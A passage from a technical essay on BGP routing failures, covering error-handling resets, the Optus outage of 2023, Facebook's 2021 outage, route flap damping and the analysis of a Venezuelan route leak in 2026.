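Publishing RFC 7606 did not change the routers already in use. On 2 June 2023, a small Brazilian network announced a route with an attribute from an unfinished standard. Many routers passed it on, but Juniper's software, which partly supported the attribute, treated it as an error and closed the connection by default. The carrier Colt was among the networks badly affected.

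The incident prompted Ben Cartwright-Cox, who runs the monitoring service bgp.tools, to test other manufacturers' software. *Grave flaws in BGP Error handling* (Cartwright-Cox, 2023) describes a program that filled attributes with random data and sent them to a test router through an intermediate one, which let through only messages that could spread across the internet. Juniper's and Nokia's routers closed connections unless the operator had turned on an error-tolerance setting. The open-source programs FRR and OpenBGPD implemented RFC 7606 but still closed connections over certain attributes. OpenBGPD did so over the new Only-to-Customer mark.

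Extreme Networks, another manufacturer, declined to treat the resets as a vulnerability. It told Cartwright-Cox that resetting under RFC 4271 was "proper", and that customers who had not required RFC 7606 had made this choice willingly. Resetting is correct if RFC 4271 is read alone, but the claim about customers is weak. Extreme's software had no setting to prevent the resets, so a customer who wanted the newer behaviour would have had to buy another product.

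### 20 May 2025

Just after 07:00 UTC on 20 May 2025, a set of routes began to spread with a corrupt *Prefix-SID* attribute. Networks use this attribute internally to control the path traffic takes through them, and it should not normally appear in announcements between networks. The main account of the incident is *BGP handling bug causes widespread internet routing instability* (Cartwright-Cox, 2025).

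In *BGP malformed update/attribute list*, a thread on the NANOG mailing list, Zhuangshunwan (2025) decoded one of the malformed BGP messages. The attribute's type was given as 40, the code for Prefix-SID, and its stated length of 28 bytes matched the data that followed. But all 28 bytes were zero, so the attribute contained no valid entries, and a router could find the error only by examining the attribute's contents.

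Different software handled it differently:

| Software | Response | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco IOS XR and Nokia SR OS, with error tolerance on | Filtered out the faulty attribute | Connections stayed up |
| Juniper Junos | Usually passed the attribute on | Neighbours received it |
| BIRD, on exchange route servers | Passed it on, having no support for Prefix-SID | Members of many exchanges received it |
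| Arista EOS | Closed the connection | The network lost all routes from that neighbour |

Many large carriers use Juniper routers. A network that connected to such a carrier through an Arista router could lose its internet access, probably for up to ten minutes. Exchange points use *route servers* to relay routes among their members, so that each member does not need a separate BGP connection to every other. Hutchison (AS 9304), one of the carriers on the path, belonged to many exchanges, and their route servers widened the damage by passing on its messages.

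Cartwright-Cox counted around 100 networks with problems by looking for unusually many route changes for a network's size. The count is an estimate because other events can also cause route changes. The bgp.tools service normally receives 20,000 to 30,000 BGP messages per second, but received well over 150,000 during the incident. In the thread Simon Lockhart (2025) started to ask whether others had seen connections drop, the operator Ryan Rawdon reported losing 11 of 12 IPv4 connections to providers at two sites in Virginia. The error messages there ran from 07:01:51 to 07:08:08. A Swiss network received six of the faulty messages from the carrier AS 3356, discarded the attribute each time and lost no connections.

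### Which carrier added the attribute

The faulty routes came from several origins, so a carrier along the way probably added the attribute. Every faulty message had travelled through the same four networks, in this order: AS 138077, AS 151326, Starcloud (AS 135338) and Hutchison. Cartwright-Cox found clean copies of the affected routes that had passed through the first two, which leaves Starcloud or Hutchison as the likely source.

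The message itself does not show which network attached the attribute, because the AS path does not record this. Another flag, the *Partial* bit, was set in the message that Zhuangshunwan decoded. Under RFC 4271, a router sets this bit when it adds a transitive attribute to a route it did not originate, but also when it passes on a transitive attribute it does not recognise. Either the carrier that added the attribute or any later router that relayed it could therefore have set the bit.

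### Who complied in 2025

The carrier that added the attribute sent contents that were invalid for Prefix-SID and let an internal attribute out of its network. Cartwright-Cox suggests that someone may have configured an external connection as an internal one. If so, the router followed its configuration when it let the attribute out, but its owner almost certainly didn't want that result. The mistake would not explain the all-zero contents, which may have come from a software fault.

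The BIRD route servers complied fully with RFC 4271, because they did not support the attribute and had to pass it on.

Juniper's case is harder to judge. RFC 4271 requires a router to pass on transitive attributes that it does not recognise, but to check the values of those it does. Juniper's *BGP Error Messages* lists the attributes that its software checks for errors, and Prefix-SID is not among them. But Niels den Otter of the Dutch network SURF posted a log in which Juniper routers flagged Prefix-SID as malformed on a route for a private network. At least some Juniper software could therefore read the attribute, which weakens the defence that the routers did not recognise what they relayed. Cartwright-Cox criticises Junos for avoiding a reset while forwarding the faulty message to others, often customers.

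The Arista routers followed the 2006 rule instead of the 2015 one. Cartwright-Cox concludes that their error-tolerance code was missing or faulty. Operators in the thread noted that version 4.29.8 of Arista's software changed how it handled some malformed attributes, and one reported problems on switches running 4.29.7, but nobody there confirmed that the newer version would have avoided the problem.

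Whether the Arista routers complied with "the specification" therefore depends on which documents it includes. RFC 7606 updates RFC 4271, so a router that applies only the older document does not follow the current standard. But a manufacturer can choose which documents to support, and the older one still describes a working version of BGP. The routers disconnected over one bad attribute because of the manufacturer's software, and their owners had probably never chosen that behavior.

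### Old and new rules in the same network

If every router checked every attribute, either rule would contain the damage. Under the old rule, the first router to receive the bad message would close its connection to the router that had produced it, and the message would go no further. Under the new rule, that router would remove the affected routes and keep the connection. In 2025 the message travelled far because many routers passed it on without checking it, and it did harm when it reached some that checked it but still applied the old rule. An operator that had upgraded all its own routers could still have lost connections because a neighbour had not upgraded.

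The same combination caused trouble twice in October 2025, this time with the Only-to-Customer mark. Qrator's *The case of mysterious BGP session resets* traces the fault to a flag that wrongly indicated a two-byte length field. Receiving routers combined the length byte, 04, with the next byte, 00, and read the mark's length as hexadecimal 0400, or 1,024 bytes, instead of the correct four.

On 7 October, the Internet Association of Australia (2025) reported an outage at its exchanges after their route servers relayed such an attribute "as expected" and members' routers closed their connections. *bird 2.0.8 malformed attributes* (Hilliard, 2025) describes another case on 24 October, in which route servers running old versions of BIRD corrupted the mark themselves. Newer routers treated the route as withdrawn, while some older ones reset the connection under RFC 4271. BIRD's developers had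 fixed the fault shortly after releasing version 2.0.8, but some exchanges had not upgraded.

Operators can protect themselves by deleting unfamiliar attributes at their borders, as GTT and Arelion did with the Only-to-Customer mark. This breaks the pass-along rule and can prevent other networks from using new features, including ones designed to make routing safer.

Manufacturers have gradually changed their defaults. Juniper's software has tolerated errors by default since version 24.2R1, although older versions remain in use. But the July 2026 draft replacement for the base document, by Rekhter and colleagues, still has routers close the connection after most errors in an announcement. The draft notes that other specifications modify this behaviour, but its list of the important ones is unfinished and does not yet include RFC 7606.

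## The Optus outage of 2023 and other protective rules that caused harm

Routers sometimes protect themselves by disconnecting when they receive too many routes, as they do when they receive faulty messages. On 8 November 2023, about 90 routers did so at almost the same moment and took down the network of Optus, Australia's second-largest telecommunications company, for about 12 hours. The outage affected 10.2 million subscribers, according to *The Optus network outage*, a chapter of an Australian Senate committee's report. Trains in Melbourne stopped for an hour because drivers could not talk to their control centre.

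### From an upgrade in North America to a national outage

Optus's parent company, Singtel, runs an internet exchange called STiX, which supplies Optus with routes to networks abroad. Worthington (2023), in *Optus Outage Origins (OOO, nasty)*, reproduced the technical part of Optus's submission to the Senate. Together with testimony from Optus's executives, it gives this sequence:

1. Singtel upgraded software at a STiX site in North America, which took one of Optus's usual links out of service.
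2. Optus received routes from another Singtel router instead. This switch was expected, but the second link had a different configuration, and a surge of routing information arrived over it.
3. Optus's network accepted the new routes and passed them through several layers of its core.
4. At about 4:05 am Sydney time, the routes exceeded a preset limit on about 90 provider edge routers, which connect customers' services to the core. Each router cut itself off from the core.

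Optus did not explain why the second link brought so many more routes. According to iTnews' *Optus outage blamed on edge router default settings*, engineers found the fault through alerts about IPv6 prefixes.

| Sydney time | Event |
|---|---|
| 4:05 am | The outage begins. |
| 6:33 am | Optus's first public statement tells customers that they can still make emergency calls. |
| 7:02 am | Optus tells the regulator that the outage is affecting emergency calls. |
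| 10:21 am | Engineers find that resetting the routing connections restores service. |
| 2:00 pm | 98% of mobile sites are working again. |
| 4:00 pm | Optus declares the outage over. |

To outside observers, the routing data made Optus look more reachable than it was. Madory's *Digging into the Optus Outage* uses traffic measurements from the monitoring company Kentik to show that traffic to and from Optus fell almost to zero. Optus was still announcing about 40% of its usual address space, but traffic to those addresses also fell by more than 90% because the routes led to a network that could no longer deliver it.

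Public data also showed a spike in BGP messages about Optus's prefixes. *An Analysis of the Optus National Outage and Recommendations for Enhanced Regulation* (Gregory, 2023) attributes the outage to this spike, but Madory argues that the spike was a consequence of the outage. When a network withdraws a route, routers elsewhere try and announce one alternative path after another before giving up. Madory's explanation is more convincing because the spike concerned routes to Optus's own addresses, whereas the surge that triggered the limits came from abroad.

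### One limit on ninety routers

By default, a prefix limit closes the connection to a neighbour that announces too many routes, to keep the router from running out of memory and crashing. Edwards (2023) notes in *Optus downtime chat + affecting SMS verification toTelstra?*, an Australian operators' discussion, that operators can have the router log a warning instead. RFC 4271 also lets a router keep the connection and refuse the extra routes. Edwards knew of no product that did this and thought it would make routers behave inconsistently, presumably because the routes a router kept would depend on the order in which they arrived.

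Closing a connection at the border of a network contains the problem, because the network loses only one neighbour. Inside the network, the same rule can spread the problem. Before Optus published its explanation, Doering (2023) described in *Optus/Akamai* how this could happen. A border router accepts too many routes and sends them through a route reflector to every other router. The internal connections then all reach their limits and close, and the routers lose contact with each other.

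The danger depends on how the two limits compare. Suppose that a neighbour sends *R* routes, that the border router accepts at most *E* from it, and that each internal router accepts at most *L*:

- If *R* > *E*, the border router closes its connection to the neighbour, and the surge stays outside.
- If *R* ≤ *E* and *R* ≤ *L*, every router can hold the routes and nothing happens.
- If *L* < *R* ≤ *E*, the border router accepts the routes and every internal router disconnects.

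The third case is impossible if *E* ≤ *L*. With several neighbours, the border limits must keep the combined number of routes below *L*. Madory suggested that Optus might have set a higher limit at its border than inside. Having no border limit would have had the same effect. Optus has not published the values, but in the same Australian discussion Christopher O'Shea guessed that the internal limit was a Cisco default of 524,288 IPv6 routes.

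iTnews' *Optus had not contemplated an outage as big as November 8* reports that each service in an Optus exchange had at least one backup router, and that voice and data traffic could switch to another part of the country. Backups help most when routers fail independently. If two routers each have a one in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day, and their failures are independent, the chance that both fail that day is one in a million. But if routers have the same limit and receive the same routes, a surge that disconnects one disconnects them all, so the chance of losing all of them to a surge is the same as the chance of losing one, whether there are two or 90.

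Removing the limits might not have prevented the outage either. Meuse (2023), in *Optus/Akamai*, called limits on internal connections unwise, but Madory describes a July 2022 outage at the Canadian company Rogers that such limits guard against. Rogers had removed a filter, and the global routing table flooded into the core and overwhelmed the internal routers until they stopped passing traffic. An internal limit should be paired with a stricter check at the border so that the limit is rarely triggered.

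A second default may have made the outage longer. Madory notes that when a Cisco router closes a connection for exceeding a prefix limit, it normally keeps the connection closed until someone resets it. This stops the router from reconnecting to a neighbour that is still sending too many routes, but it also means a surge lasting minutes can disconnect a network for hours.

### Repairing a network from the outside

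Engineers spent about six hours looking for the cause. They investigated six theories, including an attack, a fault in customer authentication and a mistake in Optus's own overnight work. They reversed that work, but it had no effect. About 150 engineers and technicians took part, supported by another 250 staff and five suppliers.

Optus managed its network through the network itself, so it could not restart some of the routers remotely and staff had to travel to them. In all, the company rebooted about 100 devices at 14 sites. Some of the people managing the incident worked for Nokia in India. Doering had pointed out that in such a failure, routers can also lose their connection to the servers that store their logs, which makes it hard to find out what happened. In 1980, BBN's staff had likewise had to patch the ARPANET through the ARPANET itself.

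The usual precaution is *out-of-band access*, a separate network that engineers can use to reach equipment when the main one is down. Gregory argues that Optus either had no separate control network or had one that did not work, and notes that equipment for restarting routers remotely had existed for more than 30 years. Buxton (2023), writing in the Australian discussion, complained that Optus's submission did not cover out-of-band access. The submission describes part of the recovery as remote, so Optus must have kept or regained some access, but too little to avoid the site visits.

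Optus had rehearsed for smaller failures. One exercise simulated the loss of all of Western Australia together with an attack on an exchange in South Australia. No exercise covered a failure of the entire network, which a shared setting made possible.

### Why phones did not switch to another carrier

Australians call 000 (Triple Zero) in an emergency. If a phone cannot reach its own carrier, it should place the call through any other carrier's towers, a feature called *camping on*. Telstra, which runs the service that answers these calls, told the Senate that its network accepted such calls normally throughout the outage, including some from Optus customers.

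The feature failed for other customers because some of Optus's 3G towers kept broadcasting when its 4G and 5G towers did not. The 4G and 5G towers lost contact with the core and automatically stopped broadcasting, which engineers call *wilting*. ABC's *Telcos to be forced to share real-time outage information after Optus triple-0* (2024) quotes a government-commissioned review, led by Richard Bean, which found that some phones tried to call through the 3G towers, received an error and did not search for another network. A phone farther from an Optus tower could therefore have had a better chance of reaching help. Optus landlines had no alternative network and could not make emergency calls.

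Optus did not give the review this explanation until January 2024. It had first told senators that 228 emergency calls had failed, then 229, but that January it raised the figure to at least 2,697. The earlier counts were too low because someone had searched its records with the wrong setting. Carriers must check on the welfare of people whose emergency calls fail, and Optus had used the incomplete list to decide whom to contact.

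ACMA's *Optus pays $12 million penalty for Triple Zero outage* (2024) gives the final findings of the regulator, the Australian Communications and Media Authority. Optus failed to give 2,145 people access to the emergency service and did not carry out 369 welfare checks. Its subsidiaries paid more than A$12 million in penalties.

### Trigger, default and configuration

The companies involved agreed on most of the facts but described the cause differently:

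| Date | Party | Account |
|---|---|---|
| 13 November 2023 | Optus | Changes from "an international peering network" exceeded preset safety levels on key routers. |
| 15 November 2023 | Optus spokesperson, as reported by the ABC | Singtel's exchange was responsible. |
| 16 November 2023 | Singtel | The extra addresses triggered "preset failsafes" in Optus's network. The upgrade "was not the root cause". |
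| 16 November 2023 | Optus, to the Senate | The limits were Cisco's default settings. The upgrade led to the change in routes but did not cause the incident. |
| November 2023 | Cisco | Its routers "performed as configured". |
| November 2024 | ACMA | Optus failed in managing its network, and the outage "should have been preventable". |

Optus's chief executive, Kelly Bayer Rosmarin, denied that Optus and Singtel had contradicted each other. The Parliament of Australia's *Optus' response to the network outage* quotes her distinction between the "trigger" (the upgrade) and the "root cause" (the routers). The distinction is reasonable, but Optus's first statement had not made it, so readers naturally thought Optus was blaming the other network. Bayer Rosmarin resigned three days after the hearing.

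Optus and Cisco can also both be right, because a default setting that an operator has never changed is still part of the router's configuration. They disagree about who chose the setting. Bayer Rosmarin said that the routers had used a failsafe "that our team was not aware of", which implies that Cisco had chosen it and Optus had, at most, left it in place.

The routers complied with RFC 4271, which permits such limits, and followed their configuration, but Optus did not want the result. Under community norms, Optus should have limited the routes it accepted at its border. It is unclear whether Singtel broke a norm, because that depends on what the extra routes were. If its second router should never have sent them, this was a leak, but if they were legitimate, Singtel did only what an upgrade required.

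### Was the outage beyond Optus's control?

ACMA called the outage preventable, in effect rejecting the idea that its cause lay beyond Optus's control. Optus could not control or test Singtel's upgrade, but it knew that links go out of service and that traffic then moves to other links. The surge did damage only because Optus's network let it in and Optus's routers disconnected when it arrived. Optus could change both behaviours, and soon after the outage it told the Senate that it had reconfigured its gateway routers to stop large routing changes from spreading.

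Optus's executives had already conceded much of this. Bayer Rosmarin said the network should have coped with the change. Lambo Kanagaratnam, who ran its networks, said Optus should have had defences against changes on a partner's network and did not have them that day. Madory considers such defences essential because neighbouring networks leak routes all the time. Buxton also wondered why no other network seemed to have suffered from the same surge. The lack of other failures would be strong evidence against Optus if other networks had received the same routes, but nobody has shown that they did.

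Optus had control over the setting even though it did not know about it. If ignorance were an excuse, an operator would be safer from penalties the less it knew about its own equipment. Optus was also the only party that could see its border limits, its internal limits and the number of routes it carried. Cisco had some control too. It could not know which default would suit each customer's network, but it knew what the default was and could have warned customers against using the same limit throughout a network.

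Singtel could also have prevented the harm, because it controlled what its second router sent. That makes at least two companies, and perhaps three, that could have prevented it. ACMA did not have to choose among them, because the emergency call rules place a duty on the carrier that serves the caller. It penalised Optus for failed emergency calls and missing welfare checks, not for cutting off 10 million people. Optus maintained that its customers had no automatic right to compensation for being cut off.

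It is also harder to judge how much control Optus had over the emergency calls than over the outage itself. The calls depended on how phones responded to a tower with no working network behind it, which phone manufacturers decide. Bayer Rosmarin told the Senate that the emergency system, which involved carriers, manufacturers and Telstra, was supposed to pick up calls when a carrier failed. Optus did control whether its 3G towers stayed on the air, and it later said it had improved its ability to shut them down. But if the company took more than two months to work out how the phones and towers had interacted, its staff may well not have foreseen the problem. Bean found that during the outage "No single body could see the whole picture".

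Assigning responsibility to whoever had control works fairly well for the Optus outage because one company owned both the border and the 90 routers behind it. It doesn't settle who is responsible in the ring of three networks with conflicting preferences, since any of the owners could end the oscillation. Unexamined defaults and divided control also make it hard to decide who is responsible for the actions of AI agents.

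No court tested ACMA's view, because Optus paid the penalties under infringement notices. A court may yet rule on a later Optus outage, which blocked emergency calls on 18 September 2025. *Inquiry into deadly Optus emergency call outage found failures in firewall upgrade* (Manekar and Lahiri, 2025) reports that two people died and that the inquiry found a series of failures in a firewall upgrade. ACMA (2026) has since sued Optus Mobile in the Federal Court, alleging 1,005 contraventions with a maximum penalty of A$250,000 each, or about A$251 million in total. One reason it gave for suing was that the outage happened so soon after the one in 2023.

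### Facebook's name servers, 2021

On 4 October 2021, Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram disappeared from the internet for several hours. Facebook's name servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into addresses, used BGP to announce how to reach them. Each server checked its connection to the company's data centres. If the check failed, the server withdrew its routes, so that users' requests would go to a healthy server elsewhere.

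During maintenance, a faulty command cut the connections between Facebook's data centres. The servers were working, but all of them failed the health check and withdrew their routes, leaving none to take over. ThousandEyes' *4 reasons facebook went down so badly last week* lists this link between the health check and BGP as one of four root causes, along with the command. Cloudflare's *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet* reports that, from outside, Facebook's names stopped resolving and its addresses were unreachable.

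At Facebook, as at Optus, a rule for removing a faulty machine removed all of them when they shared the same problem. But Facebook's health check caused less of the damage than Optus's limits did, because with the data centres cut off, Facebook's services would mostly have failed even if the name servers had stayed reachable. A safer rule would let a server withdraw only while enough others remain. Such a rule is hard to implement because a server that has lost its connection may also be unable to find out how many others remain.

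### Route flap damping

Route flap damping, which worsened the AS 7007 incident in 1997, is meant to stop one unstable route from burdening routers everywhere. *RIPE Routing Working Group Recommendations on Route Flap Damping* (Bush, Pelsser and colleagues, 2013) explains that a router adds a penalty each time a route changes, suppresses the route if the total exceeds a threshold, and restores it once the total has decayed to a lower threshold.

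*Route Flap Damping Exacerbates Internet Routing Convergence* (Mao, Govindan and colleagues, 2002) showed that route flap damping can greatly prolong convergence for routes that are fairly stable. A network that withdraws a route once and then announces it again can find it suppressed for up to an hour. This happens because routers search for alternative paths after a withdrawal, which also produced the spike of messages about Optus. A distant router may receive many announcements after one withdrawal, and it penalises each as if the route itself were unstable.

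Suppose each change adds 500 points to a route's penalty, the penalty halves every 15 minutes, and the router suppresses the route when the penalty exceeds 2,000 and restores it when the penalty falls below 750. If one failure produces five changes in quick succession, the penalty reaches 2,500 and the router suppresses the route for about 26 minutes. With twelve changes, the penalty reaches 6,000 and the suppression lasts 45 minutes. The original failure may have lasted only seconds. The effect is worst in well-connected networks, because there are more alternative paths to try.

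In simulations, Pei, Massey and Zhang found that this accounted for only about 30% of the delay after a single change. Much of the rest came from routers affecting each other's timers. When one router restores a route, it announces the change, which can add to the penalty at another router and keep the route suppressed there for longer. They describe damping as a simple procedure at each router, but say its effect in a large network was poorly understood.

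Manufacturers' defaults were part of the problem here too. AfNOG's *Route Flap Damping History*, a training slide for African network operators, calls them too severe and notes that many providers switched them on "without thinking". The defaults also differed between manufacturers, so routers treated the same route inconsistently. RIPE, the forum of European network operators, responded with common settings, which it revised until 2001.

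Operators had some warning of the effect that Mao and colleagues analysed. A contributor to the RIPE mailing-list thread *Route Flap Damping* (2002) pointed out that RIPE's recommendations had described it since 1998, though less clearly. In 2006, RIPE advised providers not to use damping with the software then available, saying that "the cure has become worse than the disease". Routers had also become more powerful, so unstable routes were less of a burden than in the mid-1990s.

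The advice changed again in 2013, when Bush and colleagues proposed keeping damping but raising its threshold. In the measurements that RIPE published with the new recommendations, the default threshold of 2,000 reduced the volume of route changes by 47%, but suppressed 14% of all prefixes at some point. Thresholds of 12,000 or more still reduced the volume while suppressing far fewer prefixes. At that level, damping mostly affects routes that keep changing, not those that failed once and recovered.

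## The Venezuelan route leak of January 2026 and the limits of public monitoring

After the Optus outage, a parliament and a regulator could question the companies involved. Most routing incidents lead to no such inquiry, so outsiders have to rely on the BGP messages that some networks choose to share. On 2 January 2026, those messages showed Venezuela's state-owned telecommunications company, CANTV (AS 8048), leaking routes. Early the next day, US forces attacked targets in and around Caracas and captured President Nicolás Maduro. Analysts who read the same public data disagreed about whether the leak was related to the attack.

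### Espionage or a loose filter

Helton (2026) raised the suspicion in *Radar #16*, an issue of a weekly security newsletter. A US general had said that Cyber Command and other agencies helped "create a pathway" for the forces approaching Venezuela, so Helton searched public routing data for traces of a cyber operation.

Cloudflare Radar, a free site that publishes routing and traffic data, listed a leak at 15:40 UTC on 2 January, about 14 hours before the first explosions. CANTV had taken routes from one of its providers, the Italian carrier Sparkle, and passed them to another, the Colombian carrier GlobeNet. Radar did not list the prefixes, so Helton extracted them from an archive of raw BGP messages. All eight were in a block of 4,096 addresses belonging to Dayco Telecom, a hosting and telecommunications company in Caracas. Some of the addresses belonged to banks, internet providers and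 mail servers.

Helton argued that traffic from A to B can detour through C, and that whoever controls C, even for a few hours, could collect a great deal of intelligence. But Helton also wrote that BGP anomalies are frequent and that many questions remained open. CANTV's number appeared nine times in a row in the leaked paths. This practice, called *prepending*, makes a path longer and so less attractive to other networks, which is hard to reconcile with an attempt to intercept traffic.

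Herdes, writing for Cloudflare, thought an accident more likely, for three main reasons. CANTV was already a provider of Dayco, so it hardly needed a leak to get into the path of Dayco's traffic. The leaked route had been made less attractive, while an interceptor would want to make it more attractive. Radar had also recorded eleven leaks by CANTV since the beginning of December.

Herdes also suggested how a mistake could have caused the leak. Suppose that CANTV's export filter towards GlobeNet is simply a list of its customers' prefixes. While Dayco announces its prefixes directly to CANTV, the filter works, because CANTV is passing on a customer's route. If the direct route disappears, CANTV's router selects a route to Dayco through one of its own providers. The prefix is still on the list, so the router announces this route to GlobeNet too, and CANTV ends up carrying traffic between two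 providers. The filter would need to check which neighbour the route came from as well as the prefix. (Cloudflare's faulty rule in Miami, three weeks later, had the reverse gap, since it checked the type of route but not the prefix.)

The best of these arguments is that CANTV leaks routes often. It has had eleven leaks since the beginning of December, including the one on 2 January, or about one every three days. If leaks occurred independently at that rate, the chance of at least one in any given 24 hours would be about 28%. Leaks often come in clusters, which lowers that chance, but a leak on the eve of the attack would still not be a remarkable coincidence.

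The argument based on CANTV already being Dayco's provider is weaker. If the direct route had disappeared, as Herdes's own explanation assumes, then without the leak GlobeNet's traffic for Dayco would have bypassed CANTV.

Helton had also noted that Sparkle did not fully use origin validation. Herdes pointed out that this made no difference, because the leaked routes had the correct origin. A check on the path, such as ASPA, could have caught them.

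### What route collectors record

Both analysts relied on *route collectors*, which are servers that open BGP connections to volunteer networks and store the messages those networks send, but carry no traffic. The two best-known public systems are RouteViews, based at the University of Oregon, and RIPE NCC's Routing Information Service (RIS). In *Iberian peninsula power outage and RIS*, Aben and de Kock (2025) counted more than 1,400 connections to RIS, of which just over 300 supplied a full set of IPv4 routes.

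Each connection is a *vantage point*, which shows the routes that one router has selected and is configured to share, but not the alternatives it did not select. Under the export rule, a network announces its peers' routes only to its customers, so a link between two small peers is visible only from a vantage point in one of them or in one of their direct or indirect customers.

Few networks host a vantage point. *next gen BGP data collection* (Holterbach, 2026) reported that a newer service, bgproutes.io, received data directly from about 100 networks, roughly 0.13% of all autonomous systems, and called this "far from sufficient" for accurate monitoring. The service also pools its data with those of RIS, RouteViews and two other systems, for a total of more than 5,000 vantage points. These would cover about 6% of autonomous systems if each were in a different network, but the true share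 is lower because some networks have several connections to collectors.

To recognise a leak, an analyst also has to know which networks are customers of which. Contracts are private, so monitoring services infer these relations from the paths they observe. Herdes checked CANTV's relation to Dayco with a tool that draws on 1,813 vantage points. Paths from about 180 of them (9.9%) showed the two networks as neighbours, and the rest showed no link. Of those 180, nearly all indicated that CANTV was the provider, a few indicated that the two were peers, and none indicated that Dayco was the provider. This is fairly good evidence that CANTV is Dayco's provider, although the 180 observations are not independent, since many of the vantage points may have received the route through the same few carriers.

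Automatic leak detection began in 2007, when Jared Mauch built a simple detector that used a list of the carriers with no providers of their own. A path that obeys the valley-free rule crosses at most one link between peers, so it can contain at most two of these carriers. Mauch's program reports a leak when it finds three in one path. It still runs, but it misses leaks between smaller networks. Cloudflare Radar, which added leak detection in 2022, covers far more. It infers the relation between each pair of neighbouring networks, then looks for any path that breaks the rule.

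Both systems evaluate each message separately. If a single announcement contains an improper path, they report a leak, even if the next message replaces the route a second later.

### Path hunting and ephemeral leaks

According to Madory's article *Ephemeral Leaks and Automated BGP Route Leak Detection* (APNIC blog, May 2026), this method produces many reports of leaks that hardly matter. These leaks arise from *path hunting*, the process behind the burst of messages in the Optus outage.

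When a network withdraws a prefix, its neighbours lose their routes at once, but more distant routers still hold routes that other networks announced before the withdrawal reached them. When a router's best route disappears, it selects the next best and announces it. That route may also be invalid, and when its withdrawal arrives, the router tries another. This repeats until the router finds a route that works or has none left. As a result, one withdrawal triggers about ten times as many announcements as withdrawals. One of Optus's prefixes took more than 20 minutes to disappear completely from the networks that feed RouteViews.

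Withdrawals do not always involve a fault. Cloudflare describes a customer that sends its traffic through Cloudflare only during an attack and withdraws the announcement afterwards.

During the search, routers try paths they would not normally use, and some of these run through a network with a gap in its export filter. Madory calls the result an *ephemeral leak*. The log below shows one from 31 March 2026, as AS 6057 reported it to RouteViews. The prefix, 193.201.241.0/24, belongs to AS 41730.

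| Time (UTC) | Path announced by AS 6057 | Leak? |
|---|---|---|
| 13:08:33.0987 | 6057-6461-8717-41730 | No |
| 13:09:00.0657 | 6057-6461-3257-48452-8262-8717-41730 | Yes |
| 13:09:00.9815 | 6057-6461-8717-41730 | No |
| 13:09:24.4294 | 6057-6461-3257-48452-8262-8717-41730 | Yes |
| 13:09:24.4295 | 6057-2914-3356-8717-41730 | No |
| 13:14:57.4962 | Withdrawal | |

At first, AS 6461 reaches the prefix through AS 8717. As the prefix starts to disappear from parts of the internet, AS 6461 switches to a path through AS 3257. That path exists only because AS 48452 passed a route it had learned from AS 8262 on to AS 3257, which the export rule forbids. Less than a second later, AS 6461 returns to its earlier path. The leaked path comes back after another 23 seconds and lasts a ten-thousandth of a second before AS 6057 switches to a different neighbour. The last route remains for five and a half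 minutes before AS 6057 drops it. Radar listed the episode as a leak by AS 48452.

Madory argues that many of the leaks reported on Radar, "perhaps most", are ephemeral and have little or no effect on traffic. The article supports this with a handful of cases rather than a count, so the share remains an expert's estimate. No clear line separates ephemeral leaks from others; in another example, leaked paths through AS 7713 lasted almost a minute. To separate harmful leaks from the rest, a detector would have to track how long each improper route lasts and how far it spreads, as the monitoring company Qrator does in its reports on major leaks.

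Brief leaks can still be useful warnings. Madory recalls raising the same complaint at a conference in 2018, about a talk that counted leaks in the thousands. Alexander Azimov, who helped design ASPA and BGP roles, agreed that many were by-products of normal routing changes, but replied that each one exposes a gap in some network's policy that could later let a larger leak through. Azimov wanted leaks to be reported to the networks with the gaps instead of tallied in bar charts. AS 1's missing export filter in the four-network example was such a gap.

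### The Venezuelan leak, message by message

Madory also examined one of the Dayco prefixes, 200.74.226.0/24, which twice became briefly unreachable on the afternoon of 2 January. GlobeNet announced these routes to it around the first interruption:

| Time (UTC) | GlobeNet's route to Dayco |
|---|---|
| 15:35:39.90 | Through CANTV, then CANTV's provider AS 23520 |
| 15:36:09.37 | Through CANTV and AS 23520, then Sparkle |
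| 15:36:28.54 | Through AS 6461, avoiding CANTV |
| 15:36:51.72 | None (withdrawal) |
| 15:40:19.44 | Through Arelion, avoiding CANTV |
| 15:40:19.71 | Through CANTV, then Sparkle |
| 15:40:49.57 | Through CANTV, then AS 23520 |

The leak that Radar reported, from Sparkle to GlobeNet, appears in the second-to-last row and lasted 30 seconds. Helton's extract from the RIS archive shows the same change at two other networks, also after 30 seconds. Thirty seconds is the suggested interval between successive announcements in the BGP specification, so the duration probably reflects a timer rather than anyone's decision.

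But only the version through Sparkle was short-lived. AS 23520 is also a provider of CANTV, so the routes through it were leaks too, and Madory found that one of them already existed at the top of the hour. It returned within a minute of the reported leak. Any traffic for Dayco that reached GlobeNet in those periods would therefore have passed through CANTV for longer than the 30 seconds of the Radar event, so Helton's point C did exist, at least for that traffic.

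The log also weakens the argument from prepending. At 15:40:19.44, GlobeNet had a route to Dayco with three entries in its path. About a quarter of a second later it switched to the leaked route, which had 13, probably because CANTV is its customer and local preference favours customer routes. The repeated numbers could deter only networks beyond GlobeNet that had other routes to Dayco. Still, an interceptor would have lost some traffic by prepending, for no obvious gain. Operators also have an ordinary reason to prepend their number, which is to steer incoming traffic away from a particular link.

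### What an AS path cannot show

An AS path lists networks, but not why any of them selected or exported the route. Herdes's explanation of CANTV's filter is an inference from the routes it let through, and other configurations could have produced the same routes. The messages also don't show whether the link between CANTV and Dayco failed or someone switched it off.

The path can also be false. BGPKIT's *A 2026 BGP Hijack Campaign Against Chinese ISPs* (2026) reconstructs a campaign that began in June, when two networks announced 13 small prefixes from inside Chinese carriers' address blocks. From 19 July, the attackers evaded origin validation by keeping the true origin in the path and inventing the hop next to it, so that AS 402425 appeared to be a provider of the carriers. One snapshot of the public data contained 1,294 China Mobile prefixes with forged paths.

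Forgery is unlikely in the Venezuelan case because CANTV was a direct customer of GlobeNet and had leaked routes before. But all the leaked paths that the three analysts published passed through GlobeNet, so the evidence depends on what that one network announced.

Route data also reveal little about traffic. When the power failed across Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, traffic at four internet exchange points fell by 33% to 70% within minutes, according to the Internet Society's *When the Lights Went Out*. Most core routers kept running on batteries or generators. Aben and de Kock found no corresponding change in the volume of RIS messages, although millions of people were offline.

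### Automatic detection of anomalies

Leak detectors apply a fixed rule to each path. Anomaly detectors instead learn what normal BGP data look like and raise an alarm when the data change. Their results depend heavily on the kind of failure and the network.

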